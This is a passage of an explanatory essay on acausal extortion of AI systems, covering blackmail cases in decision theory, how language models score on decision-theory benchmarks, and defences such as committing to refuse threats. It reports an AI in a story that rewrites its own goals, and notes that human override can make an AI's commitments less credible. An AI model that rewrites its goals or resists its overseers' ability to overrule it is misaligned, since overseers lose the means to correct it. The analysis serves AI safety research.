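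Asking also moves the decision to the principals, who may be no better at resisting threats. People probably cannot do the necessary modelling themselves, but an AI that reports its findings would do it for them. A distant agent that expected them to order the AI to comply would then have the same reason to threaten as before. The principals might also be unavailable. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* surveys ways in which AI systems trying to do what their overseers want could still enter conflicts that the overseers do not endorse. In one, a catastrophe leaves the overseers unable to stop the AI from acting on a mistaken idea of their preferences.

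The AI with impartial values is the most exposed of the three. The instruction-following AI is safer against demands that require secrecy or speed, but it is only as safe against other demands as the people who instruct it.

### A failure of alignment or of competence

By Christiano's narrow definition, which he now calls "intent alignment" (AXRP podcast, 2021), an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what its principals want. An AI that gives in to a distant agent to protect its principals meets this definition, even though it has made a mistake. In *Implicit extortion*, Christiano says the definition should be narrow enough that an aligned AI can fall victim to extortion, just as it can lose at chess. He was discussing threats that an AI learns from experience, but the reasoning applies equally to threats that it infers.

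An AI can mishandle extortion even when it understands what its principals want. It may know exactly how bad the threatened outcome is, but lack a way of acting that discourages threats without leading threateners to carry out too many of them. This differs from the mistake of an AI that injects someone with heroin on the grounds that the person will then want more. That AI has misunderstood what the person values.

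Unlike an AI that gets better at chess, which loses fewer games, an AI that gets better at modelling other agents becomes easier to extort unless it also gets better at deciding how to respond. One view is that the two skills would develop together, because once an AI has settled which possible worlds it cares about, finding the decision procedure that does best across them is largely a matter of mathematics and fact. The opposing view is that discovering a threat requires mathematical and empirical reasoning, which developers can train by checking the AI's answers, whereas responding well requires philosophical judgement about decision theory and ethics, where there are no established answers to check against. An AI might then be able to discover threats some time before it knew how to handle them. Neither side has shown how long that period would last, and an AI could do permanent damage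 even if it were short.

An AI might also keep a poor decision procedure after it becomes capable of finding a better one. Another route to unwanted conflict that the Center on Long-Term Risk describes is that developers, or the AI systems themselves, lock in a design that cannot solve commitment problems.

This failure of competence can still cause harm, and it can become a failure of alignment. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI is aligned when it makes the mistake and unaligned immediately afterwards. Under the broader definitions that also require good results, it was never fully aligned. The choice of definition does not change what happens, but it affects where people look for a remedy. Better training in what humans value would not correct the AI's error, because its values were not at fault. It therefore makes sense to group acausal extortion with other errors in acausal reasoning, such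 as missing a good trade, as a source of AI risk separate from wrong goals.

The same distinction determines when acausal extortion is a counterexample to an AI alignment proposal. Suppose someone claims that a training method produces AI systems that try to do what their principals want. An AI that gives in to a distant agent is no counterexample to that claim. If the claim is that the method guarantees a good outcome, one possible case in which all five premises hold is enough to refute it. Most people who propose a method claim only that it makes a bad outcome less likely. A critic would then need to estimate how probable the case is and show that the alternatives do better. An AI trained by another method might give in just as readily, or might be harder to extort only because it cared less about what its principals value.

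## How different decision procedures respond to a threat

Decision procedures differ in what they count as a consequence of refusing a threat, and decision theorists have built several blackmail cases that show this difference. In each, someone predicts how the target will answer before deciding whether to contact it. These cases are easier to follow than threats from a distant agent because the target actually receives a message.

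### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who has information that incriminates both herself and the agent. She has written a program that, once started, will publish the information unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. The program automatically sends the agent a letter demanding the $1,000, and she can't stop it once it is running. She predicts the agent perfectly and starts the program only if she expects the agent to pay.

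The program removes a weakness of ordinary threats, since she never has to decide whether to do the harm after a refusal. But she is risking $1,000,000 to gain $1,000, so by the formula for when a threat pays, she must be more than 99.9% sure of getting the $1,000.

Suppose the letter arrives. A CDT agent pays because it reasons that the program is already running, so it can lose either $1,000 or $1,000,000. An EDT agent also pays because, given that the letter has come, the news that it has paid means a loss of $1,000, while the news that it has refused means a loss of $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee that both will pay, so she can safely blackmail either agent. Before the letter came, both agents would have paid for a way to bind themselves to refuse.

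An agent that follows functional decision theory refuses to pay, even after it receives the letter. It compares what would happen if its decision procedure, given such a letter, produced "pay" or "refuse". Because the blackmailer's prediction depends on the same procedure, the agent would almost certainly get the letter and lose $1,000 if the output were "pay", but would almost certainly never get the letter if it were "refuse". An updateless agent reaches the same conclusion by comparing the two policies using the probabilities it had before any letter arrived.

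A perfect predictor would never send a letter to an agent that refuses, so the interesting question is what happens when she makes mistakes. Let *e* be the probability that she starts the program against an agent that will in fact refuse, and suppose that she always blackmails agents that pay. Let *d* be the payment and *H* the harm. A policy of paying loses *d*, and a policy of refusing loses *e* × *H* on average. Refusing is therefore better only if

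*e* < *d*/*H*,

which is $1,000/$1,000,000, or 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares use an error rate of 0.09%. The refuser's expected loss is then $900, and their agent refuses. At 0.11% the expected loss would be $1,100 and the agent would pay. (Their paper prints this second figure as 0.011%, which must be a slip, since the expected loss would then be only $110.)

CDT and EDT agents use the same ratio but apply it to the probability of harm if they refuse now that the threat has been made, which is 100% in this case. The updateless agent applies it to the probability that a refuser would both receive the threat and suffer the harm, which is 0.09%.

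In the running example, the distant agent demands 10 units and threatens 50, so the break-even is 20%. The threatener might also mispredict agents that pay. If it predicts both kinds of agent correctly with probability *a*, payers lose 10 × *a* and refusers lose 50 × (1 − *a*), so refusing is better when *a* is above five sixths, or about 83%. In mechanical blackmail, the threshold is about 99.9%. A small demand backed by a very large threat is therefore the hardest to refuse, because refusing is better only against a very accurate predictor.

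### Evidential blackmail

EDT agents are also vulnerable to someone who does them no harm at all. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, imagine an AI that trades on the stock market. It thinks there is a 0.4% chance that a scandal will bring down the head of a company it has invested in, which would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher has read the AI's code and can predict it perfectly. The researcher also finds out whether there is a scandal, and then sends the AI a message in exactly two circumstances:

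- there is no scandal, and the AI will pay $100 million on receiving the message; or
- there is a scandal, and the AI will refuse to pay.

The message explains this rule and asks for $100 million, but doesn't reveal whether there is a scandal.

An EDT agent that receives the message pays, because paying is better news than refusing. The researcher is honest and never mispredicts, so if the agent pays, there must be no scandal, and it loses $100 million. If it refuses, there must be a scandal, and it loses $150 million.

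The table shows what this costs it.

| | Scandal (0.4%) | No scandal (99.6%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that pays on receiving the message | No message, loses $150 million | Message, pays $100 million | $100.2 million |
| Agent that refuses | Message, loses $150 million | No message, loses nothing | $0.6 million |

The chance of a scandal is 0.4% in both rows. Paying only changes whether the message arrives when there is a scandal or when there isn't, and the agent hands over $100 million nearly every time there is no scandal. The EDT agent overlooks this because it compares only the two cells in which a message arrives, one from each row.

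A CDT agent refuses, because paying can't affect whether there is a scandal. An agent that follows functional decision theory also refuses, but the two disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. Suppose each has refused and suffered the scandal. The CDT agent would say that if it had paid, it would still have received the message and would have lost $100 million on top of the scandal, which implies that a perfect predictor would have been wrong. The other agent would say that if it had paid, it would never have received the message.

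Defenders of EDT often reply to awkward cases by arguing that if an agent already knows its own inclinations, its act gives it no further evidence about what caused them. This answers the smoking example, but Yudkowsky and Soares show that it fails here. In their version of the case, the bad news is a termite infestation that costs $1,000,000, and the demand is for $1,000. An EDT agent pays even if it knows itself perfectly and knows that it is going to pay. It would refuse if it chose its policy before the message arrived, because it would then compare the two average losses in the table.

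This case is not extortion as defined earlier, because the researcher neither causes the scandal nor threatens to. It is closer to selling someone good news. It also has no simple counterpart in cases where the parties have no contact, because the trick relies on the researcher controlling when the message arrives.

### Retro blackmail

A CDT agent that saw mechanical blackmail coming would want to rewrite itself to refuse. But Soares and Fallenstein argue that it would repair only part of its weakness to blackmail, so advanced AI systems may not remove it without help.

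They first give their own version of the mechanical case. A researcher who has the AI's code can release a computer virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million within a day. The researcher will release it only if the code shows that the AI would pay. If the AI can rewrite itself before the researcher gets the code, CDT recommends that it make itself refuse to pay, because the researcher will then read the new code and not release the virus.

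In *retro blackmail*, the researcher already has the AI's original code. The AI can still rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, and the researcher accounts for this when predicting what it will do. A CDT agent doesn't rewrite itself, because it reasons that the prediction comes from the old copy, which it can no longer influence. If the researcher expects it to refuse, no virus will come whatever it does now. If the researcher expects it to pay, the virus will come, and the AI will be $50 million better off if it can still pay. Rewriting itself therefore never seems to help and might hurt. The researcher predicts this reasoning and releases the virus.

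The AI might spend money to stay exploitable. If it were certain that the researcher expected payment, it would pay $49 million to stop someone from turning it into a refuser, because that plus the $100 million demand comes to $149 million, which is less than $150 million.

When a CDT agent rewrites its own decision procedure, the new one takes account of predictions made from its code after the rewrite, because the rewrite can affect them. Anyone who works from an earlier version of the code can still exploit the agent. According to Soares and Fallenstein, this is true even if the agent rewrites itself as soon as it comes into existence. They say EDT has a similar instability.

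A version of CDT that selects the best policy instead of the best act will refuse in the ordinary virus case, but it still pays in retro blackmail because it treats the researcher's old copy as independent of itself. To refuse there, the agent must also recognise that the copy reasons the same way and will reach the same conclusion. If the agent adopts a policy of refusing, the copy will too, and the researcher will see that there is nothing to gain. Functional decision theory and Dai's updateless decision theory both take this shared reasoning into account.

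Every threat from a distant agent resembles retro blackmail in this respect. Neither an AI nor its developers can physically affect what a distant agent believes about the AI, however early they act. A CDT developer might build a refuser to discourage blackmailers who will later read its code, but would see no such benefit against a distant agent.

### The same procedures without contact

In mechanical blackmail, the CDT agent pays because its $1,000 stops a program. In the running example, no message can reach the distant agent, so paying 10 units would stop nothing, and the distant agent will act on its prediction either way. A CDT agent that is sure of its own situation therefore refuses, though it still has no way to deter threats.

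A CDT agent becomes vulnerable if it thinks it might be a copy of the AI inside the distant agent's simulation, because its answer would then reach the distant agent directly. Let *k* be the probability it gives to being the copy, and suppose the distant agent will do 50 units of harm if the copy refuses. Suppose also that the copy still cares about its principals outside the simulation, and that a payment does them 10 units of harm if made outside the simulation and none if made inside it. The expected harm is then 50 × *k* units if the CDT agent refuses and 10 × (1 − *k*) units if it pays, so it pays if *k* is above one sixth.

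EDT and updateless agents already account for the link between the copy's answer and their own, so suspecting that they are a copy makes less difference to them. The two kinds of agent differ once the AI has worked out what the threatener will do.

| | No message, and the AI has only a rough idea of possible threateners | The AI may be the threatener's simulated copy | The AI has worked out that the threatener will harm it if it refuses |
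|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Refuses, because paying has no effect on a distant agent | Pays if it gives more than a one in six chance to being the copy | Refuses, unless it might be the copy |
| EDT | Pays only if refusing would raise the chance of harm by more than 20 percentage points | Applies the same test | Pays |
| Updateless | Refuses if distant agents mostly leave refusers alone | Follows the same policy whether it is the copy or the original | Refuses if the threatener adopted its plan only because it expected the AI to give in |

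An AI that follows EDT and has only a rough idea of the threatener could easily refuse, because if threateners avoid targets that won't give in, its refusal is evidence that nobody is threatening it. The AI may lose this protection if it thinks further and concludes that a particular distant agent is committed to harming it after a refusal. That conclusion has the same effect as receiving a blackmail letter. Refusing is now evidence that the AI will be harmed, so EDT favors giving in.

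The updateless agent's entry in the last column needs two qualifications. First, some threateners might harm refusers regardless of what response they expected, out of spite or because of a rule they apply to everybody. Against such a threatener, refusing loses 50 units and paying loses 10, so paying is the better policy. Second, updateless agents set aside their observations, but a conclusion an AI reaches by thinking is not an observation in the ordinary sense. To set it aside, the AI would have to choose its policy before thinking the matter through. The threatener could try to do the same, which raises the problem of who commits first.

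### Is it irrational to refuse once the threat has arrived?

An agent that has received the blackmailer's letter knows that the blackmailer has already acted. It will lose $1,000 if it pays and $1,000,000 if it refuses, and critics of functional decision theory find it absurd to choose the larger loss. Wolfgang Schwarz has made this kind of objection, as has William MacAskill in a 2019 critique of the theory. Someone can agree that a reputation for refusing is useful, and even that an agent should bind itself to refuse if it gets the chance, and still think that an unbound agent should pay once it has the letter.

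The dispute over mechanical blackmail arises because agents that refuse to pay do better as a group, but the few who are targeted anyway would have done better by paying. Suppose 10,000 agents pay and 10,000 refuse, and the blackmailer wrongly targets refusers 0.09% of the time. The payers lose $1,000 each, or $10 million in total. Nine of the refusers lose $1,000,000 each, or $9 million in total, and the other 9,991 lose nothing. Each of the nine could have saved $999,000 by paying, without increasing the other refusers' losses.

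Defenders answer that no agent can arrange to pay only when it is one of the nine. An agent that would pay in that position would also pay whenever it got a letter, and the blackmailer would have predicted this and targeted it from the start. The critic treats the letter's arrival as fixed when judging the choice, while the defender treats it as depending on the choice. Yudkowsky and Soares add that their agent would not want to switch briefly to CDT in order to pay, because a procedure that allowed such switches would attract more blackmail.

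Some versions of the objection are easier to answer. The refusing agent responds to the letter, rather than ignoring it as evidence, by considering what its procedure should do when given one, and it might act quite differently if no letter came. Another version is that the agent must believe it controls the past or mathematical facts. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT agents are no better off in a deterministic world, where an agent can take only one action but still has to imagine taking the others in order to compare them. If that is legitimate, they see no reason why an agent should not imagine its decision procedure giving a different output.

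They concede that such an odd conclusion might be a sign that the theory will do badly in some case nobody has thought of. They reply that they know of no "fair" problem in which it systematically does worse than its rivals. By their account, a problem is fair if the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in it, but they have no precise definition of fairness. Suppose somebody keeps a copy of an agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on behaviour, but the original agent can't avoid it and others can.

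In practice, an agent may not know whether a threat depends on its decision. Functional decision theory doesn't recommend refusing every threat. If a blackmailer sent letters to everyone without predicting anything, *e* would be 100% and the theory would recommend paying. The argument for refusing therefore requires an accurate view of what the threatener's choice depends on. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent is given this information, and Soares and Fallenstein say that nobody has a fully satisfactory account of how to reason about what would follow if an algorithm had a different output. An agent might at least be able to check a human blackmailer's record. An AI has no such record for a distant agent, so it could follow the theory faithfully and still refuse when it should have paid, or pay when it should have refused.

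### What language models do

Researchers have started to test which of these patterns of reasoning language models follow. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems. Its current form, DTBench, has 537 multiple-choice questions, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Some 407 have objectively correct answers and test whether a model understands decision theory. The other 130 ask about the model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

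More capable models tend to prefer EDT's answers to CDT's. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) credits Oesterheld's group with first finding this trend and quotes Anthropic's report of the same pattern in its evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7. In one analysis of DTBench results from 2026, the correlation between a model's score on the capability questions and its preference against CDT was 0.8 across all the models tested, 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's. Nobody has established the cause, but suggestions include training on text from LessWrong, where CDT is unpopular, and a better understanding of the problems.

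A high score for EDT on this benchmark is little evidence of whether a model would pay a blackmailer. EDT and functional decision theory both recommend one-boxing, but only EDT recommends paying in mechanical and evidential blackmail. The researcher Emery Cooper looked at 17 attitude questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. In Cooper's view, EDT and functional decision theory give the same answer to 13 of them. Of the other four, two separate ordinary EDT from its updateless version, one separates EDT from functional decision theory only because it mentions EDT by name, and one is unclear.

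Some of the other questions measure more than one thing. In one, an AI assistant notices that its user's program will produce an agent that acts more in line with CDT than with EDT. The question is whether the assistant must warn her. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which counts as a CDT answer, though a model could say no without favouring CDT.

When asked directly which decision theory is correct, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory in 100 out of 100 trials. But in a separate test of Newcomb's problem, Claude Fable took both boxes under the default prompt and one box when told to disregard what most philosophers think. The theory a model endorses may therefore not reliably predict how it would respond to a threat.

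Kundu and colleagues tested models' choices rather than their opinions by putting nine models in a Prisoner's Dilemma. They told each model how similar the other player was to it, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and collected ten answers for each setting.

| Model | Response as the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defect at 0%, and reach full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80% |
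| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates most often at 80% similarity (70% of the time), then falls back to 0% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Always defects |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both choices at every level, cooperating slightly more as similarity rises |

When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. In their written reasoning, the models that cooperated mainly cited their own payoffs, and hardly ever the total for both players. Many treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and calculated their expected payoff from that, much as an EDT agent would. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whose choice it couldn't affect, even at 100% similarity. If it reasoned the same way about threats, it would ignore a distant agent but give in to mechanical blackmail.

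The models did not distinguish well between good and poor evidence of similarity. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to scores that were random noise. Models that read one another's reasoning also consistently judged themselves highly similar. An AI that wrongly believes its choices are linked to other agents' choices could give in to a threatener that has no real model of it.

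An agent also needs to predict what others will do rather than assume they think as it does. *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) studies prediction between agents that influence each other without communicating and whose interests partly conflict. In a comment on related work, Chan warns that a model that relies on this assumption may cooperate with models that exploit it, and sees some evidence that GPT-5 has this weakness.

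Training can also unintentionally move a model towards CDT. In one experiment, researchers further trained Kimi K2.6 on Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself. The training method reinforced the model's attempts that scored above their average. Since defecting scores higher whatever the opponent does, this rewarded defection.

After training on a problem close to the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the model was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 of its answers switched from favoring EDT to favoring CDT, and two switched the other way. Developers are unlikely to train a commercial model on such a problem, but more ordinary training that involves several AI systems might have a similar, weaker effect.

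## Defence by ignoring threats

A threatener that knows its target will never give in has nothing to gain by making a threat. Developers might try to bring this about by building an AI that never thinks about threateners, or one that can think about them but predictably refuses to give in.

### Being out of reach

Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, points out that a threat has to reach its target to work. A racketeer can't sell protection to a customer he never finds at home, and a kidnapper can't collect a ransom from relatives he can't contact. Schelling suggests a law that would confine a victim's friends and relatives as soon as a kidnapping occurs, so that kidnappers would expect nobody to receive their demands, though he admits that it may be impractical.

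The target has to be impossible to contact before the threatener commits to the threat. Being out of town when the messenger arrives doesn't help if the threatener can no longer withdraw it. Schelling thinks genuine ignorance may work better than pretence because it is more convincing, but if the threatener isn't convinced and goes ahead, both sides lose.

In acausal extortion, the AI learns of the threat through its own reasoning rather than from a messenger, so it avoids the threat by not doing that reasoning. It has to stop before it works out a specific demand, because an AI that stops only after that has in effect received the threat and refused it.

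The AI might not have to be completely ignorant of the threat. Suppose the distant agent in the running example punishes every AI that doesn't comply, including those that never inferred the threat. Developers could then make the threat unprofitable by keeping the AI's chance of inferring it below one third, even if the AI would always give in after inferring it. This doesn't work against a distant agent that punishes only AIs that inferred the threat and then refused.

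### Not thinking about distant superintelligences

On Arbital, Yudkowsky recommends designing the first advanced AI so that it "just does not think about aliens, period". He would make an exception only if its developers were extremely confident that it was robust and shared their values.

This would mean working against what he calls an instrumental pressure, a tendency to pursue something because it helps with almost any goal. An accurate picture of the universe is useful for almost any goal, so a capable AI has a reason to ask what else is out there even if nobody tells it to. Developers would also have to keep the AI from considering a question that arises naturally from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have seen no sign of alien civilisations.

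It is hard to stop an AI from reasoning about acausal extortion without blocking other subjects. The AI might still need to reason about astronomy, evolution and the future of technology, all of which lead towards the blocked subject. The blocking mechanism must also recognise that subject, so some part of the system has to represent it. And a user could describe the threat to the AI, becoming the messenger that acausal extortion otherwise lacks.

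Yudkowsky notes that the danger disappears to the extent that an AI can't model a dangerous mind or can't consider "logical decision theories", such as functional decision theory, which take account of logical links between an agent's choice and other agents' predictions. Preventing the AI from considering these theories would not be enough on its own, because an EDT agent can give in to a threat it has inferred, and so can a CDT agent that thinks it may be a simulated copy. The AI would also lose the reasoning that recommends refusal, although its developers could still give it a rule to refuse.

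### Christiano's objections

Paul Christiano, commenting on the Arbital entry, called the worry about simulating a hostile superintelligence "really unconcerning". He gave three reasons.

- The problem would arise only if AI development on Earth were so slow that having an AI speculate about aliens was a far more effective route to powerful AI than what developers were already doing. He thought that developing AI so slowly was a dead end anyway, for other reasons.
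- As mentioned earlier, developers will need such a powerful AI to judge its own robustness correctly in any case.
- Concerns that AI researchers will dismiss as crazy need stronger support than this one has. If such concerns usually turn out to be unfounded, researchers will stop listening to real concerns that sound crazy, and will dismiss people who work on AI safety.

Yudkowsky's reply, already mentioned, concerned an AI that holds back most of its abilities while modelling a mind that does not. He thought that if developers were relying on such a limited AI, letting it think deeply about hostile superintelligences could ruin their plan. He largely accepted the point about public credibility and would not put this problem high on a list of things to explain to sceptics, just as he avoids scenarios involving nanotechnology even though he finds the physics straightforward.

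Christiano's objections were to the worry about simulating a hostile mind, and not all of them apply to blackmail. Extortion needs a model that reveals a demand and a penalty, which might take much less computing power than a mind able to escape from the AI. The AI could also arrive at such a model by following up an ordinary question, without anyone using speculation about aliens to speed up AI development. His point about robustness applies better, as explained earlier. His point about credibility concerns what to raise in public, not whether anyone could extort an AI.

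### Committing to refuse

An AI that can't avoid thinking about threateners could still be a poor target. With an updateless commitment to refuse, the running example goes as follows:

1. The AI settles on a policy of refusing, because that policy looks best before it knows anything about a particular threatener.
2. The distant agent models the AI and predicts that it will refuse.
3. The distant agent compares its options. Making the threat and carrying it out would lose it 5 units, while making no threat would lose it nothing.
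4. It makes no threat, and the AI's principals keep the 10 units that a more compliant AI would have given up.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that agents following functional decision theory always act as they would have bound themselves to act, so an AI that reasons this way needs no special mechanism for ignoring threats. Other agents have to change their incentives. Pruss (2015) describes an agent that lowers the value it places on outcomes in which it gives in, for instance by promising not to or by building robots that will punish it if it does. In the running example, giving in saves the principals 40 units once the threat is in place, so the penalty would have to exceed 40 units. The agent loses nothing from the penalty as long as it never gives in.

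*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) tells a story in which an AI realises that somebody could control it by threatening to kill people or destroy paperclips, both of which it cares about. It therefore rewrites its goals so that giving in to blackmail is extremely bad by its own standards, and makes the change in a way that convinces potential blackmailers that it is real.

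*Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) analyses a model in which a threatener cannot extract any money if it can't commit to carrying out its threat and would lose by doing so. A distant agent in that position could not extort even an AI that had made no commitment to refuse, provided the AI understood the agent's position. A commitment to refuse therefore matters mainly against threateners that can commit themselves or have some other reason to carry out their threats.

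### What the threatener has to know

A commitment to ignore threats deters only a threatener that can detect it. Miller and colleagues likewise say that changing an agent's goals is useful only if other agents can at least partly observe the new goals. Baumann notes in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that agents gain by signalling that they won't give in, whatever their real policy is, so appearing firm is poor evidence of being firm. A government can make its refusal to pay ransoms more believable by announcing it, because it would then lose credibility by paying. A distant agent sees no announcements or record of past refusals, so it has to work out the AI's policy from its model of the AI.

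Suppose the distant agent can learn from its model only what AI systems of this general type do, and that 60% of them give in. The agent then gains an average of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 units from each AI it threatens. It therefore threatens them all, and the principals of each AI that refuses lose 50 units. A single AI can't escape this by being firmer than the others, because the share that gives in has to fall to one third or less before the threats stop benefiting the agent. Baumann compares measures against extortion to a public good, which benefits everyone but which each agent would prefer others to provide. AI systems that reason alike might avoid this problem, since each could treat its decision as settling what the others do.

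An early AI could benefit from being much worse at prediction than a distant superintelligence. Baumann reports an argument that the worse predictor has the advantage because the better predictor can verify the worse one's commitments. By this argument, a superintelligence that could predict the early AI perfectly would be easy to deter. The AI would also benefit from being unable to see the superintelligence's commitments, as long as the superintelligence knew the AI couldn't see them.

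### Threateners that act regardless

Some threateners may not care whether a threat gets them what they demand, and others may gain from the harm itself. Baumann gives the example of mafia members, who might earn respect by carrying out threats. If a reputation for ruthlessness were worth 8 units to a distant agent, doing the harm would bring it a net gain of 3 units, and a refusal would not deter it. Shavell and Spier find that the success of such a threat depends on whether the threatener can repeat it after being paid. If it can, the target has less reason to pay.

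A distant agent might also have committed to punishing refusers before it considered how the AI would respond. It has a motive to do so, because a commitment never to give in deprives the threatener of a possible payment, as Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. If both sides have committed themselves, the agent carries out its threat.

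The AI therefore has to consider how common these threateners are. Let *q* be the fraction of potential threateners that will harm any AI that refuses, even if they predicted the refusal. Assume that the rest predict perfectly and threaten only AIs that will comply, and that no threatener harms an AI that complies. Complying then loses 10 units per potential threatener, while refusing loses an average of 50 × *q*, because only the undeterred threateners go ahead. Refusing is better when *q* is below 0.2, the same break-even ratio of demand to harm (10/50) as before.

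A more selective AI would give in only to threateners who would make the threat even if they expected a refusal. Pruss's agent is similarly selective, committing to refuse only blackmailers who predict well and would have left it alone if they had expected a refusal. The table shows the AI's average loss per potential threatener under the three policies.

| Fraction that cannot be deterred | Refuse everyone | Comply with everyone | Comply only with the undeterred |
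|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 units | 10 units | 0.5 units |
| 10% | 5 units | 10 units | 1 unit |
| 20% | 10 units | 10 units | 2 units |
| 40% | 20 units | 10 units | 4 units |

The selective policy looks best in every row, but adopting it could change which row applies. If an AI gives in only to threateners it can't deter, the others have a reason to become undeterrable, or to appear so. Suppose 10% of threateners would be undeterrable if the AI refused everyone. The selective policy then does worse than refusing everyone if it raises that fraction above 50%. An AI that knows little about distant agents has no good way to estimate the fraction or how far its own policy would raise it.

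Another compromise is to give in occasionally. If an AI complied 30% of the time, the distant agent would lose an average of 0.5 units by threatening it, so the agent would still do better not to make the threat. If the agent threatened it anyway, the AI's principals would lose 38 units on average instead of 50. But to choose the right percentage, the AI has to know how much the agent would lose by carrying out the threat. If that loss were only 1 unit instead of 5, the agent would gain an average of 2.3 units from an AI that gave in 30% of the time. If the AI doesn't know the size of the loss, the safest way to deter the agent is never to give in.

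### Telling threats from offers

An AI that refuses threats but wants to trade has to tell threats from offers of trade. The difference depends on the baseline, meaning what would have happened without the demand, and the AI can't work this out from the payoffs alone. *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* also points out that once the demand has been made, the AI knows the baseline has not occurred, so its rule has to depend on a situation it knows is not real.

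An AI that mistakes an offer for a threat loses a beneficial trade. In the earlier case of a distant agent whose factory does harm as a by-product, refusing to pay the agent to close the factory leaves the principals 40 units worse off. If the AI wrongly rejected one such offer in ten, they would lose an average of 4 units per offer.

Mistaking a threat for an offer is harmless if it happens rarely enough. Suppose a distant agent disguises its threats as offers and can't predict which ones the AI will see through. If the AI mistakes fewer than one in three for genuine offers, making the threats isn't worthwhile, so a rational agent won't make them. If it mistakes 40% of them, they become worthwhile. The AI then gives up 10 units in 40% of cases and its principals suffer 50 units of harm in the other 60%, for an average loss of 34 units per threat, compared with 10 if it always gave in. An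 AI that is bad at recognising threats could therefore do more damage by trying to refuse them than by giving in every time.

A threatener would also look for exceptions in the AI's rule of ignoring threats. Schelling describes how a negotiator can release an opponent from a commitment by showing that it doesn't apply to the current case. A distant agent could try this by setting up its situation so that the AI would classify its demand as an offer. A rule with fewer exceptions is harder to get around, but it rejects more good deals.

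Developers could avoid the classification problem by forbidding the AI to make any deal with a distant agent. Schelling describes a similar case, in which negotiators meet to discuss tariffs on cheese and cars. One side might threaten a punitive tariff on some other product, but the threat fails if the other side's representatives have no authority to consider other products. An AI with no authority to spend resources on distant agents would be in the same position. It would give up any gains from acausal trade, including deals like the one to close the factory. That may be a small loss for an early AI, since nobody has shown that it could make such trades successfully.

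### Whether a trained model could keep the commitment

As Schwarz puts it, an agent that had bound itself would no longer make a decision when the time came, but would simply execute its plan. A language model trained to refuse threats might only have a tendency to refuse. It could still think about a particular threat, notice that its principals would lose 50 units if it refused and only 10 if it gave in, and decide to give in.

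Some evidence suggests that developers can train models to respond to threats in a chosen way. Oesterheld and colleagues used 101 written scenarios to test a different defence, which redirects threats towards something harmless. Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired response) worked much better than giving the model instructions. All their fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, now an old model. They say their methods could easily be extended to make a model give in to ordinary threats less often, and they expect this behaviour to be simpler to produce than the one they studied.

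Both fine-tuning and simple instructions had strong undesirable side effects in some tests. The tests also presented the threats as text, and the model only had to choose whether to give in. A model that concludes through its own reasoning that a distant agent is threatening it would be in a less familiar situation, and its training might not carry over.

Testing the commitment would be difficult too. Developers can present a model with fictional threats, but a model that refuses in a story might not refuse when it believes the harm is real. Even the AI might not be sure of its own commitment. In Miller and colleagues' story, the AI worries that an earlier version of itself secretly installed a mechanism to restore its old goals, and it spends considerable computing power looking for one.

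The distant agent can't test the AI. Any doubt the agent has about the AI's commitment to ignore threats makes a threat more attractive, especially if doing the harm would take few of the agent's resources.

Human oversight adds to this doubt. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) observes that an AI's commitments may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene, which gives people a reason to hand over more control. It also warns that removing humans from the loop could be disastrous when the stakes are high, for example if a nuclear submarine's warning system raised a false alarm. Principals would want the power to overrule an AI that had mistaken a good offer for a threat, or had underestimated how many threateners would act regardless. But if a distant agent expected them to use that power to give in more than a third of the time, it would have a reason to threaten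 the AI.

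## When both sides commit before they know of each other

A policy of refusing protects an AI by changing what the distant agent decides, so the policy comes too late if that agent has already committed to its threat. A threat likewise comes too late if the AI has already committed to refuse. Each side therefore gains by committing before it learns what the other has done. *The Commitment Races problem* calls this a *commitment race*.

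### A game of Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. A driver who swerves loses to one who doesn't, and if neither swerves, they crash. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver is then better off swerving.

In the running example, the distant agent can lock in its threat and the AI can lock in a refusal, either of which is like throwing out the steering wheel. Each cell shows the distant agent's result first and the principals' second.

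| | AI has locked in a refusal | AI will give in to a locked-in threat |
|---|---|---|
| Distant agent has locked in its threat | −5, −50 | +10, −10 |
| Distant agent has made no threat | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The top left cell is the crash, the worst result for both sides. The distant agent hopes for the top right cell, and the AI hopes for the bottom row. Unlike a driver who wins at Chicken, the AI gains only the absence of a threat by standing firm. If the distant agent's choice did not depend on the AI's policy, locking in a refusal could never help the principals, and it would make them lose an extra 40 units whenever there was a threat.

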